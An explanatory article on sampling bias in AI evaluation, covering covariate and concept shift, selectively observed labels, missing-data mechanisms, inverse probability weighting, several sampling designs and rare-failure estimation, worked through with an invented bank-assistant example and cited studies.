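# Sampling bias in AI evaluation: unrepresentative test inputs, selectively observed labels, and missing outcomes in conversations and agent runs

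## What an evaluation score estimates and how sampling distorts it

Sampling bias in AI evaluation is the error in a score that arises when the cases used to compute it differ systematically from those the system will handle in use. Developers, regulators and buyers usually evaluate an AI system by running it on a set of inputs (exam questions, customer requests, programming tasks), judging whether each output succeeded, and averaging the results. A case counts toward that average only if somebody sampled it, a person or a program labelled the output, and the interaction ran far enough to have an outcome. Some kinds of case are more likely than others to be missed at each of these steps. Survey statisticians and medical researchers have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI developers, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

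In an invented example, a bank's assistant resolves 90% of questions about accounts and 60% of billing disputes. In deployment, each kind makes up half of its conversations, so its true success rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%. Out of 10,000 conversations, it resolves 7,500, of which 4,500 are about accounts and 3,000 about disputes.

Three teams at the bank try to measure this. The first writes a test set in which 80% of the questions concern accounts, perhaps because those are easier to write and check, and gets 84%. The second averages the ratings that users leave. Only 2% of satisfied users leave one, against 10% of dissatisfied users. Assuming that users are satisfied exactly when the conversation succeeds, 37.5% of the ratings are positive. The third scores the logged conversations but drops those without a clear ending. This excludes 40% of the failed disputes, which users abandoned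 partway through, and the team gets 81.5%. All three teams evaluated the same assistant and did the arithmetic correctly.

### The quantity behind the score

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. For the bank, it is the share of deployed conversations that succeed. The target distribution is the mix of inputs, users and conditions that the evaluators want to draw a conclusion about, usually the mix in deployment. The source distribution is the mix their data came from. Account questions made up four-fifths of the first team's source distribution but only half of its target distribution.

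Evaluators often leave the estimand unstated, so a single accuracy figure can be read as an estimate of more than one quantity. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two of these quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The point estimates can be similar, but the confidence interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes the uncertainty from which questions happened to be selected. Two models can therefore differ statistically significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

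The bank wants to know the assistant's accuracy on the questions it receives in deployment, and neither of these measures that. Account questions still make up four-fifths of the universe of questions like those in the test set, and the assistant's generalized accuracy on that universe is 84%. Estimating accuracy in deployment takes a further step, because a wider interval does not correct for the different mix of questions.

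Stating the estimand takes little effort. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) does it in a small table. One of its studies estimates the accuracy of a single model, phi-4, over 9,324 benchmark questions. The other estimates mean satisfaction over 68,371 rated responses from 1,500 participants. The word "rated" excludes responses that nobody rated. That is a legitimate choice, and stating it lets readers who are interested in all responses see that the estimate doesn't cover them.

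### Why more data does not help

Even a perfectly drawn sample gives a score that differs somewhat from the true value. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, describes an evaluation as an experiment that gives a noisy estimate of a population quantity. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" and recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. For a success rate p on n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 questions, the first team would report 84%, plus or minus 2.3 points at the usual 95% confidence level, and with 100,000 questions the margin would shrink to 0.2 points.

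A larger sample reduces random error but not sampling bias, which depends on how the cases were selected. Collecting more cases the same way narrows the error bar but leaves the score nine points off. A large biased sample is arguably worse than a small one, because its narrower interval is less likely to contain the true score.

The best-documented case comes from vaccination surveys. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 dose. One surveyed Facebook users and received about 250,000 responses a week. In April 2021 its estimate was no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of fewer than ten people, and by May it was 17 percentage points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a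 list of addresses, was 4.2 points off, and its uncertainty intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

The same study breaks the error of a sample average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of cases observed, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The factor ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a case's outcome and whether it ended up in the data. For the bank's ratings, N is 10,000 and n is 400 (150 positive and 250 negative), so the middle factor is √24, or about 4.9. The standard deviation is about 0.433 and ρ is about −0.18. Before rounding, the product of the three factors is −0.375, which is the gap between 75% and 37.5%. The error is this large even though a correlation of −0.18 would be considered weak in most settings. Ten times as many conversations would bring ten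 times as many ratings, but all three factors and the error would stay the same.

### Shifted inputs and shifted outcomes

The 84% figure is an example of covariate shift, in which the source and target differ in their inputs but the expected outcome for any given input is the same. Account questions are as easy in the test set as in deployment, but the test set contains too many of them. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early example from a handwriting-recognition contest. Census workers had written the training digits, and high-school students had written the official test digits. Systems with under 1% error on held-out digits from the census workers did substantially worse on the students' digits. A digit's correct label doesn't depend on who wrote it, so the change was almost entirely in the inputs.

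The term "covariate shift" goes back to Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The paper is about fitting statistical models, with sample surveys as one application. It shows that when the model is imperfect, the best weight for each observation, in large samples, is the density of its inputs in the population divided by their density in the sample. This ratio, now called the importance weight, also applies directly to scoring. In the bank's test set, an account question gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a dispute gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

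Concept shift is a different problem. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines it as a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. Suppose the bank tightens its refund rules after the team has written the test set, and answers that used to settle a dispute no longer do. Success on disputes falls from 60% to 40%, and true overall success falls to 65%. Reweighting the old test set to an even mix still gives 75%, because it corrects the proportions but still uses the outdated dispute scores.

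Whether a change in the score counts as concept shift or as a change in the mix of inputs depends partly on what the evaluators record. Suppose the assistant settles 80% of small disputes and 40% of large ones, and the test set holds equal numbers of each, while three-quarters of deployed disputes are large. An evaluator who records only the topic sees success on disputes drop from 60% to 50% and would call it concept shift. One who also records the amount in dispute sees that the two rates are stable and only the mix has changed, which weighting can correct. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) make the same point about human ratings in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*. Assuming no concept shift, they note, means assuming that the recorded characteristics are rich enough to account for the ratings in both populations.

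That assumption is hard to check. Ulichney and Coston (2026) note in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that it can't be tested directly when the only labels come from the source. Changes in a fixed model's score over time do show that the test items have changed in some way. Thomas and colleagues ran two fixed OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on dated test items and grouped the results by year. Both models did better on later items in a set of questions about the news and worse on later items in a citation-prediction task. Yearly averages don't show whether the mix of questions changed or the same kinds of question became harder or easier, but either way the score depends on which years the test set covers.

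### Labels that are absent or wrong

The bank's ratings show selection bias in labels, which occurs when a case's chance of receiving a label depends on its features or its outcome. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named one form of this bias in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge releases that defendant, so researchers can test a prediction model against real outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released.

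D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the same problem at a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer approved an applicant whom the AI system would have refused, repayment records showed who was right. When the officer refused an applicant whom the system would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. These missing outcomes were the ones that mattered for expanding credit. Ratings of chatbot answers can also be selectively missing. Guerdan and colleagues point to crowdworkers who opt out of rating highly sensitive content, and to raters whom researchers exclude for failing attention checks. They call the combination of selectively missing ratings and covariate shift "evaluation sampling bias".

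Recorded labels can also be wrong. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objected that their framework leaves out the many survey errors other than sampling bias. In medicine, *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* distinguishes random label noise from systematic error, such as over- or underdiagnosis in a particular group of patients. Suppose the bank labels all 10,000 conversations with a program that mistakes a quarter of the failed disputes for successes, perhaps because the customer signed off politely. That adds 500 false successes and raises the score to 80%. A perfectly representative sample labeled by the same program would have the same error.

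Random mistakes do not cancel out either. A careless labeller who flips one label in ten, regardless of the case, marks 750 successes as failures and only 250 failures as successes. The score falls to 70%, though the assistant is no worse.

### Three kinds of missing data

Sometimes an outcome is missing altogether, as with the abandoned disputes, and the harm depends on why it is missing. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), analysts before 1976 commonly assumed that values went missing totally at random. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that made values go missing, and found the weakest general conditions under which ignoring it always leads to correct inferences. He called the central condition "missing at random". *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, part of a textbook, credits him with classifying missing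 data into three kinds, although *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) notes that his 1976 paper never mentions "missing completely at random".

Data are missing completely at random when their absence is unrelated to anything about the case. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) gives the example of a dropped laboratory sample. At the bank, a storage fault might wipe a random tenth of the logs, leaving 6,750 successes in 9,000 conversations. The success rate is still 75%, and the estimate loses only some precision. LSHTM also warns in its teaching material that many processes that seem random in this way at first turn out not to be.

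"Missing at random" is a confusing name for a weaker condition, in which whether data are missing depends only on recorded information. Suppose the bank deletes half of its dispute logs for privacy reasons, regardless of their outcome. The remaining 7,500 conversations contain 6,000 successes, so the raw average rises to 80%. But the surviving disputes are a fair sample of all disputes, and their success rate is still 60%. An analyst who knows the topic of every conversation, including the deleted ones, can compute the rate for each topic, weight the two rates equally, and recover the original 75%. Rubin's result that the missingness process can be ignored applies to an analysis that uses the recorded information in this way, but not to the raw average.

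The abandoned conversations are missing not at random: users left disputes that were failing, so whether an outcome is missing depends on the outcome itself. Of the 5,000 disputes, the log contains all 3,000 successes but only 1,200 of the 2,000 failures, so the success rate among logged disputes is 71.4% instead of 60%. Sorting by topic and weighting the two topics equally now lowers the overall score only from 81.5% to 80.7%.

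Selectively observed labels may or may not be missing at random. Ulichney and Coston assume that recorded features explain which cases got labels, and under that assumption the labels are missing at random. But a judge or loan officer may also rely on unrecorded impressions, which D'Amour calls "intangibles". If these are also related to the outcome, the recorded features are no longer enough to make the labels missing at random.

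### Weighting by the chance of being observed

*Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (de Waal and Scholtus, 2023) describes a survey as missingness by design, since the people outside the sample are non-respondents whom the statistician chose. The same correction can therefore be used for unsampled, unrated and abandoned cases. It weights each unit by the inverse of its probability of being included. Horvitz and Thompson published this method in 1952, and it is now usually called inverse probability weighting.

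Let Yᵢ be the outcome of case i, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let πᵢ be the chance that the case ends up observed, with its outcome, in the data. The estimate is

(1/N) × the sum, over the observed cases, of Yᵢ/πᵢ

Under this weighting, case i contributes Yᵢ/πᵢ if it is observed, which happens with probability πᵢ, and zero otherwise. Its average contribution is πᵢ × Yᵢ/πᵢ = Yᵢ, the same as if every case had been observed. The probability πᵢ cancels whatever its size and whether or not it depends on the outcome. Adding up all N cases and dividing by N therefore gives the true average in expectation.

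The table applies this to the bank's three figures. It assumes that the first team drew its 1,000 test questions from the 10,000 deployed conversations, and all counts are averages.

| Data | Observed cases | Raw success rate | Chance of being observed | Weighted successes | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 720 successes in 800 account questions, 120 in 200 disputes | 84% | 16% for account questions, 4% for disputes | 720/0.16 + 120/0.04 = 7,500 | 75% |
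| User ratings | 150 positive, 250 negative | 37.5% | 2% if satisfied, 10% if dissatisfied | 150/0.02 = 7,500 | 75% |
| Finished conversations | 7,500 successes, 1,700 failures | 81.5% | 60% for failed disputes, 100% for the rest | 7,500/1 = 7,500 | 75% |

Failures score zero, so they add nothing to the weighted successes and count only in the denominator. A team that did not know there were 10,000 conversations could weight the negative ratings as well, 250/0.10 = 2,500, and recover the total as 7,500 + 2,500. In the test set, the weights of 6.25 and 25 make the same correction as the importance weights of 0.625 and 2.5, because both pairs have a one-to-four ratio and differ only in scale.

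The correction increases random error. With 800 account questions and 200 disputes, the weighted test-set figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points, compared with 1.4 for 1,000 conversations sampled uniformly from deployment, because the 200 disputes now carry half the weight. Guerdan and colleagues warn that the variance becomes high when some cases have only a small chance of being observed.

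It also has two conditions, according to de Waal and Scholtus. The statistician must know the inclusion probabilities, and none of them may be zero. Overlap is the requirement that every kind of case in the target has some chance of appearing, with a label, in the source. If the first team had left out disputes entirely, it would have measured 90%, and weighting could not have corrected the result because there would have been no dispute scores to weight. The true rate could then have been anything from 45% to 95%.

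In practice, knowing the chances is the harder condition to meet. A team that draws its own sample sets them itself. When customers choose whether to leave ratings, the team has to estimate how often annoyed customers do so, and it can't do that from the ratings alone. The bank sees 150 positive ratings, 250 negative ratings and 9,600 conversations without a rating. An assistant that succeeds 75% of the time would produce these counts on average if users rated 2% of successes and 10% of failures. So would an assistant that succeeds 37.5% of the time if users rated 4% of successes and 4% of failures.

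## Defining the deployment population and drawing the sample

Before a team draws its own sample, it has to settle which cases the score is about and what counts as one case.

### Product, users and period

A usable definition of the deployment population specifies the product, the users and the dates, for instance all conversations that retail customers began in the phone app in March. "Deployment" alone is too vague because the bank's assistant may run in a phone app, on the website and in a tool for staff, and people probably ask different things in each.

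The dates from which conversations are sampled can matter a good deal. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed past ChatGPT conversations with a new OpenAI model. They sampled from a long period of traffic to broaden coverage and reduce the effect of seasonal swings. They later thought that using only the most recent traffic might have been better, because it is closer to what the next model will receive. For many kinds of failure, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between that model and the next, although changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may explain some of this.

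### Turn, conversation, user or task

The same log gives different scores depending on the unit. Suppose four customers hold ten conversations with the bank's assistant. Two customers have four short conversations each, with three replies per conversation, all correct. The other two have one long conversation each, with nine of 18 replies correct.

| Unit | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reply (turn) | (24 + 18) correct out of 60 | 70% |
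| Conversation | (8 × 100% + 2 × 50%) / 10 | 90% |
| User | (2 × 100% + 2 × 50%) / 4 | 75% |

Averaging over replies gives long conversations more weight, averaging over conversations gives more weight to customers who come back often, and averaging over customers counts each customer equally. Each can be the right choice, depending on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A bank that worries about how many false statements it issues would average over replies, and one that worries about how many customers it serves badly would average over customers. The unit can also be a task, which may span several conversations. If a customer needs three conversations to settle one dispute, counting conversations gives two failures and one success, while counting tasks gives one success.

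A team can sample one unit, such as replies, and report results for another, such as conversations, if it corrects for the difference. A uniform draw of replies picks each long conversation six times as often as each short one. Weighting each sampled reply by one over the number of replies in its conversation corrects this, raising the expected score from 70% to 90%.

The gap can be large in real products. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. Its figures for suicide risk, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare because only the message figure includes implicit signs.

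Sometimes readers can't convert a rate from one unit to another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) takes an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts (1.2%) produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Users receive responses, though, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. The only related figure it gives is for one of the four prompts, where the model was disrupted in about half of the sampled responses.

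### Counting by frequency or by harm

All of these averages treat a wrong answer about opening hours like a wrong answer about a mortgage. If some failures matter more, each case i can carry a weight cᵢ for what is at stake. With Yᵢ = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimand becomes

(sum of cᵢYᵢ) / (sum of cᵢ)

Suppose the assistant mishandles five disputes in 100, a failure rate of 5% by count. If those five concern $2,000 each and the other 95 concern $100 each, the mishandled disputes account for $10,000 of the $19,500 in dispute, or 51%.

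Pinterest weights content by views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy, so a violating post that nobody sees does not raise it.

The team should decide how to weight the inputs before it draws the sample, since a good sample for one target can be useless for another. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) describes a human-labelled sample of texts about grants, in which a text's chance of selection rises with the money involved and the 71 largest research grants and commitments are always included. Another 391 texts have no positive amount, so they can't be selected. Leaving them out doesn't bias an estimate of dollars, because they would add nothing to it, but an estimate of the share of texts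 that concern research would miss them entirely.

### The sampling frame

A sampling frame is the list from which a team draws its cases. It nearly always omits part of the population, because some users opt out of data collection, some products keep no logs, and the processing software can't read certain files. A team can document these omissions by starting with the full population and recording, for each filter in order, the rule, the number of cases it removes, and any reason to think those cases differ from the rest.

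Williams and colleagues give a good example of such a statement. Their ChatGPT sampling frame contains only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, employee traffic, enterprise accounts, traffic from OpenAI's API and its coding product Codex, and conversations with file attachments. They add that their estimates best represent this filtered traffic. Readers can therefore see that the study doesn't cover how the model handles uploaded contracts, for example.

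Counts make the statement more useful because they show how far the missing conversations could move the result. Suppose another 2,000 conversations never reached the bank's log of 10,000 because the customers had opted out or attached a file. The success rate in the log is 75%, but over all 12,000 conversations it could be anywhere from 62.5% (if every missing conversation failed) to 79.2% (if every one succeeded). Sampling more conversations from the log would not narrow that range, because the log contains none of the missing ones.

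Sampling software can also exclude content unintentionally. Dobi and colleagues use an automatic risk score to decide which content to sample more heavily, but new posts may not have a score yet. The researchers give these posts a typical score, such as the day's median, to keep them in the sampling frame.

### How benchmarks differ from real use

Public benchmarks rarely begin with a sampling frame. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers, published up to 2024, that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items. Convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data are readily available, was the only method in 12.3% of the papers and part of the method in a further 27.0%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

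The resulting mix of tasks can be far from the mix of human work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) mapped a sample of the 72,342 tasks in 43 AI agent benchmarks to US occupations. The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, supplied 1.4% of the examples, and legal work supplied 0.3%. However, employment is a rough stand-in for deployment. If programmers use agents much more than lawyers do, a representative sample of agent use would also lean towards programming.

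*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) classified 18,707 consumer questions from six health benchmarks. Managing a chronic disease was the purpose of 5.5% of them, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. People may well ask a chatbot about different things than they take to a doctor, so the gap between the benchmarks and real chatbot use could be smaller or larger. Less than 0.7% of the questions involved self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and only nine of the 73 that mentioned suicidal thoughts came from the newer benchmarks, which include the conversational one. Even if that share matched real use, nine questions would be too few to show how a model handles the subject.

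Comparing benchmark questions directly with what people type gives more convincing evidence. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares benchmark questions about climate with about 6,000 real queries to language models. Looking up facts accounted for about 60% of the benchmark's intents, about 40 percentage points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing. The benchmark questions came from two parts of a single benchmark, ClimaQA, so the figures are weak evidence about other climate tests.

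These findings don't show how much the mismatch changes a score. For coding agents, *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) measured both the mismatch and its effect on scores. It compared 718 opening requests from logged sessions between developers and coding agents with the tasks in two popular benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Of the real requests, 88% contained little beyond a statement of the problem, compared with only 7% of the benchmark tasks. The other benchmark tasks added details such as the desired behavior or the steps to reproduce a bug.

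The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks in the sparse, casual style of real users, leaving the code and the correct fix unchanged. Across seven models, the share of tasks resolved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, although the gaps between neighbouring models were small. Most of the loss came from missing information. Telling the agent what the correct behavior should be raised success on bug fixes by about eight points, while casual wording alone made little difference. Because the tasks stayed the same, the experiment isolates the effect of how people phrase requests. It doesn't cover follow-up messages, in which a real user might supply the missing details, or show whether real tasks are easier or harder than the benchmark's.

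### When an unrepresentative test is the right one

Some tests should focus on cases that are harder than those in ordinary use. For example, OpenAI tests its models on mental-health conversations it selected as likely to draw a bad response. On more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's standards 91% of the time according to automated grading, up from 77% for the earlier version. This is useful evidence that the model improved on hard cases, but it does not mean that the model mishandles 9% of conversations about self-harm and suicide in deployment. OpenAI states that these error rates do not represent average traffic.

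A stress test is the right choice for finding out whether a failure can happen at all, or whether a fix works where the old model failed. It is also the only choice for situations that no log contains yet. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million, and that old conversations may never prompt the failures that a model's new abilities make possible.

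A team can't use such a test to estimate a rate in deployment unless it sampled the hard cases from the deployment log with known probabilities. With those probabilities, it can weight the cases back to their real share. Hand-written cases can't be weighted this way because they have no sampling probabilities.

### Four ways to draw the sample

Suppose the bank can afford expert labels for 1,000 of its 10,000 logged conversations. The table compares four designs, where N is the number of conversations in the log and n is the number with expert labels. The standard errors ignore the small gain in precision from sampling a tenth of a finite log.

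| Design | Chance of an expert label | Estimate of the success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | n/N for every conversation | successes / n | 1.4 points |
| Stratified: 500 account questions, 500 disputes | nₕ/Nₕ in stratum h | sum over strata of (Nₕ/N) × success rate in the sample from h | 1.3 points |
| Clustered: 100 of 1,000 users, ten conversations each | u/U, for u users out of U | (U/u) × successes found / N | 1.9 points |
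| Two-phase: cheap grades for all, expert labels for a random 1,000 | πᵢ, set by the team | (1/N) × [sum of all cheap grades + sum of (expert label − cheap grade)/πᵢ over expert-labelled cases] | 0.7 points |

**Stratified sampling** divides the log into groups and draws randomly within each. The estimate stays unbiased even if one group gets far more than its share of labels, because each group's average is weighted by its share of the log, Nₕ/N. The groups can be based on topic or on an automatic judge's score. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested score groups in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using data that already had all the human labels. On three sets of human preferences between model responses, sampling without score groups gave an average squared error 7% to 62% higher than sampling from ten score groups in proportion to their size. The judge doesn't have to be right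 for this to work, because its scores only sort the cases into groups and the averages use only human labels.

Dividing the labels unequally is riskier. In theory, the best number for each stratum is proportional to Nₕ × Sₕ, where Sₕ is the standard deviation of outcomes in it. Under this rule, called Neyman allocation, the bank would label 380 account questions and 620 disputes, which would lower the standard error only from 1.28 to 1.25 points. A bigger problem is that Sₕ is unknown in advance. Liu and colleagues estimated it from the judge's confidence for 19 question-answering systems. Squared error fell for 13 of them, by up to 49.5%, but rose by 71.7% for another. The judge rated success as almost certain in that system's highest-scoring group, so the rule cut its labels from 25 to five, but humans approved only 77% of the group's answers. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with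 proportional allocation.

**Cluster sampling** selects whole users and takes their conversations together. A team may need this to see a customer's full history, or because it has to ask each person for consent. The drawback is that conversations from one person resemble each other, so each additional one tells the team less. The usual measure of this is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of cases per user and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same user. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, it is 1.9, and 1,000 conversations are worth about 526 independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes the same calculation for prompts written from shared templates: with 25 prompts per template and the same correlation, the effective number is only 29% of the nominal one. Confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect. An effect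 of 1.5, for example, makes them about 22.5% wider, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with several texts by one author. Benchmarks have the problem too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends standard errors that allow for clusters wherever several questions concern the same passage of text.

In **two-phase sampling**, many cases get a cheap grade and a random subset of them also gets an expert label. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes this as an alternative to the common practice of checking that a language-model judge agrees with experts on a few cases and then dropping the experts. In the table's formula, the first sum uses the cheap grades as if they were correct, and the second estimates their total error.

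The bank's grading program from the previous section graded a quarter of failed disputes as successes, which brought its count of successes to 8,000. If experts label a random tenth of the log, they will find about 50 of the 500 false successes. Each contributes (0 − 1)/0.1 = −10, so the correction is about −500 and the estimate returns to about 7,500, or 75%. Because the team set the sampling probabilities, a worse program would widen the error bar but not bias the estimate.

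How many expert labels this saves depends on how well the cheap grades predict them. Let n* be the number of labels that would give the desired precision without any cheap grades, and R² the share of the variation in expert labels that the grades explain. With one labelling probability π for all cases, Kim's formula amounts to

N/n* = 1 + (1/π − 1)(1 − R²)

For n* = 200, R² = 0.7 and 2,000 cheap grades, π is 1/31, and 65 expert labels are enough. Even with unlimited cheap grades, the team would need n*(1 − R²) = 60 expert labels. If R² is 0.1 and n* is 100, increasing the cheap grades from 200 to 400 lowers the number of expert labels needed only from 95 to 92. The team has to estimate R² in a pilot, and if it overestimates R², it will buy too few expert labels.

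The auxiliary grade can combine signals such as judge scores and a model's stated confidence. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses each signal only through the difference between its average in the labelled subset and its average over all cases. If a judge scores every case too high by the same amount, the result does not change. Stratifying and correcting draw on the same information, however, so their benefits do not simply add up. After sorting cases into ten score groups, Liu and colleagues found that even the best possible linear correction reduced squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

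### Audits, follow-up and actively chosen labels

Many teams start with labels they did not sample, and a random audit is often the cheapest fix. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) separates what audited labels establish by themselves from what random selection adds. Suppose experts audit 500 of the bank's 10,000 conversations and find 375 successes. Those labels alone show only that the success rate is between 3.75% and 98.75%, because the other 9,500 conversations could all be failures or all be successes. If the 500 were drawn at random, the estimate is 75% with a margin of error of about four percentage points, but if a manager picked them, only the wider range is certain.

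The same principle applies to checking an automatic grader. Dobi and colleagues label their daily samples with a language model and estimate its error rates from human-checked cases drawn by the same random design. Test cases chosen for convenience would give inaccurate rates if the model errs more often on content that many people see.

Follow-up deals with people who did not respond. The team draws a random sample of them, tries hard to get an answer from each, and combines the two groups:

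(N₁/N) × average among the N₁ who responded + (N₀/N) × average in the follow-up sample of the N₀ who did not

The bank has 400 rated conversations, of which 150 are positive, and 9,600 unrated ones. Suppose it contacts the customers in a random 320 of the unrated conversations, all of them answer, and 245 are satisfied. The estimate is 150 + 9,600 × 245/320 = 7,500 satisfied customers in 10,000. The follow-up also rules out the other reading of the ratings, that satisfied and dissatisfied customers left them at the same rate, because then only about 120 of the 320 would have been satisfied. The method depends on nearly everyone answering. If a tenth of the 320 don't answer, the overall estimate becomes a range 9.6 percentage points wide.

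With actively chosen labels, a team directs its experts to the cases that look most informative or most dangerous. Simply labelling the 1,000 riskiest cases would break the overlap condition. Pinterest's system instead makes risky content more likely to be drawn. The chance pᵢ of picking item i in any one draw is proportional to

viewsᵢ × (risk scoreᵢ + ε)

where the small constant ε keeps the chance above zero for everything that had at least one view. The estimate of prevalence is then

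(sum of viewsᵢ × Yᵢ/pᵢ) / (sum of viewsᵢ/pᵢ)

over the draws, with Yᵢ = 1 for a violation. Dividing by pᵢ removes the preference for risky items. Numerator and denominator are each unbiased up to the same constant; their ratio has a slight bias that disappears as the sample grows. If the risk scores become less accurate, the estimate gets noisier but does not drift.

Teams can also label in waves, using the labels from earlier waves to set each item's probability of being labeled in the next. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) develops rules for doing this. The two-phase formula remains unbiased for each wave as long as the team fixes that wave's probabilities and cheap grades before seeing its labels, and keeps every probability above zero.

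When early labels determine how many more are collected, pooling them all as if they came from one draw can bias the estimate. For example, a team might label ten cases from a stratum with a 5% failure rate, then label 90 more only if it finds a failure. About 60% of the time it finds none and records a rate of zero. Averaged over many repetitions, its pooled estimate is 2.3%, less than half the true rate. Liu and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they used pilot labels to guide the allocation and then pooled them with the rest. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

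### Rare failures

Suppose that 1% of the bank's traffic concerns large transfers, and that the assistant fails in 2% of those conversations and almost never in the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 2% = 0.02%, or one conversation in 5,000. A uniform sample of 10,000 conversations includes about 100 on large transfers and about two failures, and has a 13% chance of including no failures.

Sampling 5,000 conversations from each stratum yields about 100 failures among the large transfers. The team can then estimate the failure rate there as 2%, to within about 0.4 percentage points, and study what goes wrong. Weighting the 2% by the stratum's share of traffic gives the same overall estimate of 0.02%.

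That estimate assumes that the other 99% of traffic has no failures. The team saw none in its 5,000 conversations there, but if the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Zero failures in 5,000 conversations are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 3/5,000 = 0.06%. A rate that high in 99% of traffic would add about three times the original estimate, so the overall rate could be about 0.08%.

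A uniform sample with two failures in 10,000 conversations has an upper limit of about 0.063%. So although the stratified sample is much better for learning about large transfers, it is no better for ruling out a high overall rate. To rule one out, the team must also sample the low-risk stratum heavily. It would need 15,000 conversations without a failure to lower that stratum's upper limit to 0.02%, and 150,000 to lower it to 0.002%. If the conversations are clustered, the team needs even more. With a design effect of 1.9, the original 5,000 conversations are equivalent to roughly 2,600 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.06% to about 0.11%.

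Effective sample size, a common measure of sample quality, can understate the precision of a stratified sample like this one. It is the number of equally weighted cases that would give roughly the same precision, and the statistician Leslie Kish's standard approximation for it is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). If the low-risk stratum has no failures, drawing 5,000 cases from each stratum gives a standard error about a seventh of that from a uniform sample of 10,000. Yet Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of only about 5,100, because it uses only the weights and doesn't account for where the failures are. Dobi and colleagues also report effective sample size, but for rare violations they treat the number of violations found as the limit on precision.

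Sampling more heavily where failures concentrate can greatly reduce the number of runs an evaluation needs. With uniform sampling, measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million runs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated around 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers, and found that failures clustered tightly. In one problem, 82% of the failures by the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their method learns such patterns from a small number of runs, then samples more often from the variants likely to cause failures. To correct for this oversampling, it weights each result by P/Q, where P and Q are the variant's probabilities under the original and new distributions. In the best case, it matched the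 precision of uniform sampling with 156 times fewer runs.

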